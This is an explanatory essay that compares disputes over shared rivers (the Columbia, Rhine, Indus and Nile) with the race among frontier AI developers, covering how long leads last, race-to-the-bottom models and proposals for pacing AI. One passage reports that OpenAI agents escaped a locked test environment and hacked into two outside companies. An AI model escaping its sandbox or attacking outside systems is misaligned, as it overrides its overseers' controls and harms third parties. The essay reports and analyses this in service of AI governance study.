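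Most treaties that divide river water allocate fixed amounts based on past flows. Ambec and Dinar cite a count of 112 complaints about droughts and floods between states on shared rivers from 1950 to 2005, of which 106 concerned drought. During the drought of 1998 to 2000, Israel told Jordan that it could not supply all the water promised in their 1994 treaty, which did not specify how to share a prolonged shortage.

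The model leaves out later years, when the fear of losing future payments could make a source state keep its promise, much as the threat of a strike can make head-enders keep theirs.

### When victims pay and when they threaten

Ambec and Sprumont assume that the downstream states pay. The political scientists Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, ask when states would do so. If two states harm each other, as when both overfish the same sea, each can offer to stop if the other does. On a river, the upstream state is content with things as they are, so the downstream state has to promise a reward instead, such as money or a concession on another issue, or threaten a penalty, such as trade sanctions.

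Mitchell and Keilbach expect the choice between threats and rewards to depend on power. Victims who are stronger than the state harming them will tend to use threats, partly because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, while a promised reward has to be provided. Weaker victims will tend to offer rewards, if they reach an agreement at all, because their threats are hard to believe.

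They illustrate this with whaling, ozone depletion and pollution of the Rhine. Three cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how often the pattern holds, and only the Rhine case involves a river.

Trading one issue for another, or issue linkage, can make a deal possible when water alone would not. Suppose releasing water costs the upstream state 20 and is worth only 15 downstream. No payment would satisfy both sides. If the upstream state also wants the use of a port, which is worth 30 to it and costs the downstream state 5 to provide, swapping water for the port leaves each side 10 better off. (They could do better still by trading only the port for cash, so linkage works best when one side cannot or will not pay money.)

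States on the Syr Darya in Central Asia have used a trade of this kind. Ambec and Dinar describe an agreement under which upstream reservoirs hold back water in winter, when the upstream state would otherwise use it to generate electricity, and release it in summer for irrigation downstream. In return, the upstream state gets gas and oil.

### What three treaties bought

The Columbia River rises in Canada and flows into the United States. In a treaty that took effect in 1964, Canada agreed to build three dams that would store the spring flood and release it when the power stations downstream could use it. The United States paid 64.4 million dollars for 60 years of flood protection and gave Canada half of the extra electricity that the American stations could generate. Canada sold the first 30 years of that electricity for 254 million dollars.

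The United States, downstream, was much stronger than Canada, but it paid. This does not fit Mitchell and Keilbach's pattern well, perhaps because the United States wanted a new service from Canada rather than an end to some harm, and it is harder to threaten a neighbor into building dams than into stopping something. The payment also came from wealth that the agreement created, since a dam upstream made water more valuable downstream, as clearing the headworks does on a canal. Canada earned its share of the electricity every year, so it had a continuing reason to keep the agreement.

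On the Rhine, potash mines in the French region of Alsace dumped salt that damaged drinking water and greenhouse crops in the Netherlands. In 1976 the Rhine states signed a convention on chlorides to cut the discharges. The Netherlands agreed to pay 34 percent of the cost, Germany and France 30 percent each, and Switzerland 6 percent. The state that suffered most agreed to pay more than the state where the salt came from. Mitchell and Keilbach would expect this when the victim lacks the power to make threats.

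Payment did not bring quick results. France planned to inject the salt underground, but people in Alsace objected, and the convention came into force only in 1985. Salt levels later fell, but the mines were also running out of potash and closed in 2002, so the convention was only part of the reason. Critics complained that it rewarded a polluter, and other polluters might hold out for the same treatment.

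In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Dutch growers could also sue the French mines in a Dutch court, an option that farmers on most international rivers lack.

India and Pakistan settled their dispute mostly by dividing the rivers between them. India controlled the upper reaches of rivers that fed Pakistan's canals, and in 1948 Indian authorities cut off water to some of those canals for several weeks. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank brokered, India got the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. Pakistan got most of the use of the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about four fifths of the water.

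India, the upstream state, paid about 62 million pounds toward new canals that would bring water from the western rivers to the Pakistani fields that had relied on the eastern rivers. In return, India gained the freedom to use the eastern rivers. Other governments and the World Bank covered most of the remaining cost. Pakistan still depended on India after the division, because the western rivers also pass through territory that India controls. India may build hydropower plants there, with limits on how much water they can hold back.

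India paid in ten yearly installments. After that, neither side owed the other a regular payment that it could withhold, as the United States could withhold electricity. The treaty still survived wars in 1965 and 1971 and further fighting in 1999, so a treaty can last a long time without a continuing exchange.

### The Indus treaty since April 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and said it was placing the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The two countries fought in May until a ceasefire on May 10, but India kept the treaty suspended. Pakistan maintains that neither country can suspend it alone.

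Here the upstream state is using the river to demand a concession on something else, the reverse of the linkage Mitchell and Keilbach describe. A downstream state can't withhold water in return, so Pakistan has threatened force. In November 2026 the chairman of its senate said Pakistan would treat any attempt to block or divert its share of the water as an act of war (Arab News, *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’*, 2026).

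The Indus Waters Treaty has procedures for settling disputes, but they work only if both sides accept them. On May 15, 2026, a court of arbitration issued an award on how much water Indian power plants on the western rivers may store. According to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026), India called the court illegally constituted and the award "null and void."

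So far India has had limited means to carry out its threat, since it lacks the reservoirs to hold back most of the western rivers' summer flow. That could change with its plans for a tunnel from the Chenab, a western river, to the Beas, an eastern one, and for flushing silt from the Salal reservoir. Pakistan has objected to both. Even with only a small reservoir, an upstream state can do harm by filling it when farmers downstream need to sow or by emptying it without warning. Pakistani officials report unusual changes in river flows. Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước* adds that Pakistan objects to India's decision to stop sharing river data, which makes such changes harder to prepare for.

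In late November 2026 a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi said he would discuss the Indus Waters Treaty if India invited him to. India's foreign ministry had just said there was "absolutely no change" in its position, according to The New Indian Express' *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty*.

### Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011 and inaugurated it on September 9, 2025. The Blue Nile supplies about 60 percent of the Nile's water, and Egypt depends on the Nile for 97 percent of its water. Mereja's *What is the GERD dispute?*, which gathers these figures from news reports and NASA, lists the reservoir's capacity as 74 billion cubic meters.

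Egypt and Sudan base their claim on a 1959 agreement that gives Egypt 55.5 billion cubic meters a year and Sudan 18.5 billion. The reservoir can hold 74 billion cubic meters, which equals the two countries' combined yearly allotment. Ethiopia was not a party to the agreement and says it has a sovereign right to the dam.

The dispute is more about droughts than average years. A hydropower dam generates electricity by letting water through its turbines, so Ethiopia has its own reason to pass most of the river on. But in a run of dry years, it might prefer to refill the reservoir when Egypt needs the water immediately. Research so far has found no major disruption downstream, which Mereja's explainer attributes partly to good rains and cautious filling. The dam's effect during a long drought is still unknown.

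The three governments signed a declaration of principles in 2015 but have never agreed on binding rules for operating the dam. In August 2026 a senior adviser to President Trump said the United States was ready to resume mediation, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists* (2026). In October Egypt's water minister said his country had exhausted every path of negotiation, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations* (2026).

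On November 2 Egypt and Sudan again rejected Ethiopia operating its Nile dam without a binding agreement. They asked it to respect prior notification, consultation and consensus, according to The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026). The Watercourses Convention requires prior notification and consultation but not consensus, and a consensus rule would in effect give Egypt a veto.

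Sudan's interests are more mixed than this common front suggests. The dam should reduce flooding in Sudan and trap silt that would otherwise fill Sudanese reservoirs, and Sudan could buy cheap power. The United States paid Canada for downstream benefits of this kind on the Columbia, but Sudan could get the flood control without paying.

A deal that links the Nile to another issue also seems possible. Ethiopia has no coast and wants access to the sea, and its officials have publicly linked the Nile to the Red Sea. Egypt insists that the two issues are separate and that only coastal states should secure the Red Sea. A port would have to come from a neighbor such as Eritrea, so Egypt could offer its influence but not the port.

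### Do upstream states build more dams?

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how upstream states usually behave, because rivers without disputes seldom make the news. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, studied 4,594 dams in 381 major river basins. They divided the basins into 2,725 areas, each the part of a tributary or a stretch of river that lies in one country, and compared areas that had a foreign country downstream with areas that did not.

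Olmstead and Sigman compared areas within the same basin, allowing for differences between countries, terrain, population and position on the river, and found about 27 percent more dams where a foreign country lay downstream. Total reservoir capacity was nearly twice as large, though the difference fell to 36 percent where the border was in the next stretch of river and some of a dam's benefits may also go to the neighbor. Without these adjustments, areas with a foreign country downstream had fewer dams, an average of 1.2 compared with 2.0 in the others, but they also tend to be further from the sea and on smaller rivers.

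This suggests that governments care less about harm across the border than about harm at home. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2 percent to nearly 60 percent more dams. It also shrinks and loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out areas where a border divides a river's drainage basin, though this discards about 30 percent of the basins' subdivisions.

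Dams are also an imperfect sign of selfishness. Canada built its three Columbia dams upstream of the United States because of an agreement between the two countries, but a count of dams would treat them as evidence against cooperation. Olmstead and Sigman acknowledge that some dams, such as those for flood control, can help the country downstream.

Olmstead and Sigman's data measure a state's position on the river, not its power, so they cannot show whether a strong upstream state, such as China, cooperates less than a weaker one. They do offer a hint about bargaining. Two states should reach a deal more easily than five, so if bargaining worked, we would expect fewer dams where only one foreign country lay downstream. Olmstead and Sigman found no clear effect of the number of countries.

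The lack of a common government can't be the whole explanation. Olmstead and Sigman cite studies that find more water pollution near borders between states or counties within one country, where courts do have compulsory power.

They also find some evidence that water treaties and loans from international lenders reduce the tendency to build more dams upstream of a border. States that sign treaties may already have been on better terms, which could explain some of the treaties' apparent effect. Loans could work more directly, because a lender can refuse to pay for a dam until the borrower has consulted its neighbors. Ethiopia avoided that pressure because its central bank provided 91 percent of the dam's cost of about 5 billion dollars, and Ethiopians covered the rest through bonds and gifts.

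## What being ahead gives a frontier AI developer

Ethiopia will always be upstream of Egypt, and a farmer at the head of a canal keeps his place as long as he keeps the field. A frontier AI developer can lose its place in a few weeks. This is one of several points where the comparison between canals and AI could fail, so it helps to write it out as an argument:

1. New AI capabilities reach some people before others.
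2. The developers who have them first control something that followers need.
3. What those developers take leaves less for followers.
4. The order lasts long enough to affect how people behave.

If all four premises hold, research on head-enders should apply fairly directly to AI, but no study appears to have tested the whole argument. Few researchers have brought commons theory to AI. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies Ostrom's work to data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy, and notes that no peer-reviewed typology had yet done so across all of these. The typology sorts institutions by the resource they share and by their function, such as monitoring or settling disputes, but not by who reaches the resource first. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) covers the shared data that AI models depend on, and how companies can damage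 it or exploit it without contributing. Studies of head-enders and tail-enders in AI seem to be missing, so the comparison with canals is mostly an analogy.

### Who gets new capabilities first

A developer's own staff usually use a new model first. Paying customers come next, followed by people who rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The research organization Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

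The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, and a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The post also warns that the private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies may run open models badly in them.

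### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

Some of these changes may mean little. In Epoch's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score's margin of error spans more than ten points. A company can also stay ahead for longer than any one of its models by replacing that model with a better one.

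The order among countries has been much steadier. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. The leading American companies are therefore more like a few farms that keep trading places at the head of the canal, while Chinese developers have been behind them throughout.

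Short leads may discourage restraint, as rotation did in the village game. A developer that expects to lead for seven weeks has little reason to earn goodwill that will mostly benefit the next leader. But it may also want rules that protect followers, since it expects to become one soon.

The ranking of developers could become harder to change if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rival, and its own models let its researchers work 25 percent faster. In a year it does 15 months of work while its rival does 12, so its lead grows to seven months. If the rival gets equally good tools after four months, it does 14 months of work, and the lead grows to only five months.

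In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is some evidence that the leaders' tools are starting to matter. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work does not measure how much faster it went. Other leading companies also have strong models. If leads were growing by themselves, models should stay on top for longer, which had not happened by June 2026. Those data end before Anthropic's figure reached 26 percent, so this could have changed since.

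### What could count as the water

Three things might play the part of water, and the leader's use leaves less for followers in different ways.

| Candidate | Does the leader's use leave less for followers? | Can the leader withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | Hardly, except when chips are short | Yes |
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Only what it has bought or rented |
| Time before AI outruns safety work | Yes, and less for the leader too | No, but it can use the time up |

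Economists call a resource rival when one person's use leaves less for others. A trained model is almost non-rival, because it can serve another customer without getting worse for everyone else. Serving customers takes chips, however, so a developer that is short of them may have to ration access. The developer can also easily exclude people by refusing them an account. A closed model therefore fails both parts of the definition of a common-pool resource, which is rival and hard to exclude people from.

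A leader can still withhold access. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models, and proposed November 12 as the date. Cursor makes a coding tool, and SpaceX develops the rival Grok models. OpenAI would lose Cursor's payments by cutting it off, whereas a head-ender who takes more water grows more rice. Developers normally earn money by letting others use their models, so they have less reason than a head-ender to keep everything for themselves, unless a customer belongs to a competitor.

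Withholding can also be a form of caution. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber capabilities of its new GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A head-ender who holds back leaves more water for others, but a developer that holds back gives others less access to its model. This protects followers who might be attacked, but it also excludes some who could use the same capabilities to find flaws in their own systems. Evidence about why head-enders share water therefore can't show whether a leader will or should release a dangerous capability.

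Chips and electricity are more like water. Garrido-Merchán classes computing power for frontier models as highly rival. A chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. If factories can make 100 units of chips this year and the leader buys 60, only 40 are left for everyone else. Garrido-Merchán also notes that only a handful of firms and states have clusters of specialized chips large enough for frontier models.

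But most AI developers buy or rent their chips, so chipmakers, cloud companies and governments that control exports are closer to the source than the leading developer is. Access to chips also depends more on wealth than on position, because chips go largely to whoever can pay. A rich follower can outbid the leader for next year's chips, while a rich tail-ender still gets his water after the farms above him. Having the best model may help a company raise money for chips, but a rival with another large business can do without that help. The supply of chips can also grow as factories expand, unlike the water in a dry river.

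### Time as a shared resource

The time that a lead gives for safety work is more like a common-pool resource, though two kinds of time are easily confused. The first belongs to the leader. A developer four months ahead can spend up to four months testing a model before its follower catches up, and its lead shrinks as it does so. This takes nothing from the follower, which may benefit if the tests make AI safer for everyone.

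The other kind, which everyone shares, is the time left before AI systems become too capable for anyone to control safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would reduce the time the world has to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and divert money and effort from that work.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe this as the gap between the most advanced firm's capability and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as capability stays below the threshold. Suppose the leader starts six months of full-speed work below the threshold, which rises half as fast as the leader can move. The leader reaches the threshold in 12 months if it works at full speed, but never reaches it if it works at half speed.

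No firm can keep the others from using up this margin, and whatever one firm uses is gone for all of them. Safety research would be like maintaining a canal (provision), and advancing the frontier would be like taking water from it (appropriation). But a leader that uses up the margin also endangers itself, so it has a selfish reason to stop and is more like a herder on a shared pasture than a head-ender. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold also rises by itself, so the firms never have to decide who will pay for safety research.

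### Harm that reaches everyone else

A leader can also pass harm to followers, as the French potash mines passed salt to Dutch growers. Suppose an early release would earn a developer 50 and has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that costs the developer 1,000 and everybody else 9,000. The expected harm is 100, but the developer bears only 10 of it, so it gains by releasing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this spillover as one of the causes of racing, along with impatience and competition with rivals.

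*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, including its rivals, and compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Developers may therefore take less care than would be best even for the industry's profits.

In AI, harm can come from followers as well as leaders, whereas on a canal the last farm cannot flood the first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that only the most advanced firm's technology determines the risk of disaster, but followers can do damage with weaker models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Once many developers can cause a disaster, the least cautious one may decide the outcome.

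### Does a lead make a developer careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how a lead affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI is safe with probability $s$. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is its enmity toward the others. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

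Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds that of the second team by $\Delta$. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning would be worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1 - e)$. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

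This reverses the lesson from Nepal, where head-enders seem to leave more water when they need other people's labor. The leader in this model takes more care when it has less to fear from its followers. Both can be true because water left in the canal mainly benefits others, while a safer AI also protects the team that builds it.

The formulas also give the average chance of disaster before anyone's capability is known. The table sets $\mu$ to 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

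| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in this model. So does information, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. The percentages are not forecasts, and they all fall as $\mu$ rises and skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. Seven-week leads look worrying by this model, but nobody knows how to convert weeks into $\Delta$ or how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety work.

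### Later models and an experiment

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond. Developers in the model from *To regulate or not* (2019) advance step by step, and unsafe ones move faster. The paper distinguishes races with a near finish from those with a distant one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does. It argues that racing may bring smaller gains than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race.

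In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A disaster would end the profits of both. Each firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrinks at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's, and the safety threshold rises at a rate $g$, compared with a top speed of 1 for the firms. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Two cutoffs then determine whether the firms race:

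$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that a firm gives up when both slow to a safe pace. The higher cutoff is the growth it gives up by slowing alone, which is larger because its rival's progress still reduces its profit. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or a safe pace is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

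When both firms are willing to slow down, the one behind races until it catches up. The leader pauses or slows to the safe pace, sometimes after racing a little further, and so gives up its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival will never slow down. A leader that keeps to the safe pace until the rival catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races from the start. A small difference in profit can therefore decide whether the leader holds back. If safety is far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would lose it too much profit.

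The two models differ on whether it is safer for firms to know who is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when nobody knows. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ mostly because only the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. AI developers release new systems every few weeks or months and can adjust to what rivals do, so that model seems closer to their situation. But it covers only two firms, which seek only profit and agree on how dangerous the technology is.

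Evidence from people is more limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe to move 1 step or Unsafe to move 1.5 steps, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. They had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no difference in caution between 60 and 90 percent.

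When both players had just chosen Safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A lead did not have this effect among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that players copied each other is clearer, and a rival's Unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 80 percent. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show whether leaders care about harm to others.

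In all this work, the main threat a follower can make is to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that threat makes the leader less careful, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, the prospect of a race can persuade both firms to keep a safe pace. Unlike tail-enders in Nepal, followers in these two models cannot withhold something the leader needs.

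## What followers can withhold from AI leaders, and which canal rules carry over

Frontier AI developers need chips, electricity, customers, legal permission and skilled staff, and they get most of these from others. In Nepal, tail-enders seem to have received water because head-enders needed their labor. A similar bargain over AI would require followers to withhold something the leaders need. No study shows whether any could, so this comparison is an inference from the irrigation evidence.

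### What leaders need from other people

A strike by tail-enders on a canal works if the head-enders can't easily replace the labor and the tail-enders can bear losing the water. The table shows rough judgments of both conditions for AI.

| What leaders need | Who could withhold it | What withholding would cost them | Could a leader replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines that make them | A few suppliers and their governments | Their best customers, and perhaps American protection | Not for years |
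| Electricity and building permits | Utilities, towns, regional governments | Some jobs and tax revenue | Usually, by building elsewhere |
| Legal access to a market | The EU and other governments | Their citizens' use of the best models | Only by earning more in other markets |
| Payments and new data | Customers and publishers | Little, if a rival offers a similar model | Usually, unless many refuse at once |
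| Skilled staff | Employees | Pay and shares, unless a rival hires them | Slowly now, perhaps quickly later |

Chip suppliers could do the most damage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. But both companies get much of their growth from AI orders, Taiwan relies on the United States for its defense, and Washington could retaliate against ASML because its machines contain American parts. So far, governments have mostly used this leverage against a follower. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backs restrictions of this kind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

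A town that refuses a data center has much less power, because another town may be offering tax breaks to get it. A long dispute over a power line could still make a developer lose its lead, but a rival would take it. A boycott of one company would likewise help its rivals, much as the fine on the first player in the Colombian and Kenyan games partly benefited the second.

The European Union can act on all the leading companies at once. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is more. But a company can leave the European market. If Europe brings in 20 of every 100 euros it earns, it will accept rules that cost it 5 but may leave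 rather than accept rules that cost it 30. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

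Publishers can refuse to supply new text, but they can't take back what developers have already copied. With that text, they are like tail-enders who cleaned the canal before the season and have nothing left to withhold.

### Employees and automated research

Skilled staff are the closest equivalent in AI to the labor that tail-enders can withhold. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories came from competing companies, which matters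 because a strike at only one would help the others. But they did not threaten to stop working.

Amodei thinks recruits have influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few had done so, other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies.

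This leverage may not last. Suppose a developer earns 100 with its researchers and 20 without them, so a strike would cost it 80. If its own models could do most of the work, it might earn 70 without the researchers, and a strike would cost it only 30. Automated research would weaken the staff's bargaining position, just as permanent headworks weakened that of tail-enders in Nepal. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by Claude suggest that this has started.

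Employees also differ from tail-enders because they share in the leader's gains, and many own stock. They are more like workers on the first farm along the canal. They may press for caution because they fear a disaster, but they have less reason to press for followers' access.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher kind of leverage, the threat of sabotage. They argue that a state close to dominating the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation would deter every state from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could range from covert hacking of a training run to missile strikes on data centers. The threat would work even on a leader that needs nothing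 from its rivals. In an irrigation system, the equivalent would be a farmer threatening to smash the dam rather than to stop repairing it.

In an invented example, a state that tries for dominance gains 100 if it succeeds and loses an investment of 60 if a rival wrecks the project. Holding back is worth 20. If sabotage succeeds with probability $q$, trying is worth

$$100(1-q) - 60q$$

which falls below 20 once $q$ is above 0.5. But the rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose the other state's dominance would cost it 80, and retaliation would cost it 50 whether or not the attack worked. It then gains by attacking only if $80q$ is more than 50, so $q$ must be above 0.625. If sabotage would work 55 percent of the time, the threat would deter the leader if the leader believed it, but the rival would be better off not carrying it out.

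Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Unlike a missile launch, which is hard to mistake, progress toward a dominant AI is gradual and partly secret, so both sides may be unsure which step would provoke an attack. A state can also lower $q$ by protecting its data centers or spreading the work across several sites. Hiding the project would make a rival more nervous and perhaps quicker to strike. An attack on a nuclear power's territory could also start the kind of war deterrence is meant to prevent.

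Hendrycks and his coauthors reply in effect that the danger exists anyway, since states already spy on each other and could sabotage each other's projects. They recommend clear warnings about escalation, data centers far from cities, and inspections that could reassure rivals. Their argument is strongest for covert attacks, which cost less to carry out and are easier to deny. But those attacks are also easier to recover from, and losing three weeks to a damaged training run would not set a project back much. Even if the threat works, only a few powerful states can make it. A country that relies on the leaders' models and has none of its own would lose as much by attacking them as a tail-ender would by breaking the only dam.

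### What the leaders have promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to stay in line with the stricter measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

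As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Leads are now so short that Anthropic may seldom consider its own large enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to do so.

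The mood changed in July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

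In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman pledged to match it. On September 29, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for independent auditors or evaluators, but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force.

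By November 30, when Amodei's second essay appeared, Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The delay is almost as long as a typical model's time at the top, so it is a real sacrifice if the company would otherwise have started in November.

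### Will they restrain themselves?

Amodei thinks companies can compete to be safe as well as to be first, which he calls a "race to the top." He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The best example is Mythos, a model the company held back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." A head-ender who closes his gate while his neighbors keep theirs open does something similar, although an AI developer that delays a release may still use the model internally.

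The same newsletter gives reasons to distrust the new delay. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and only Anthropic will know when training starts. The company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its November stock listing. The newsletter's writer still believes the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

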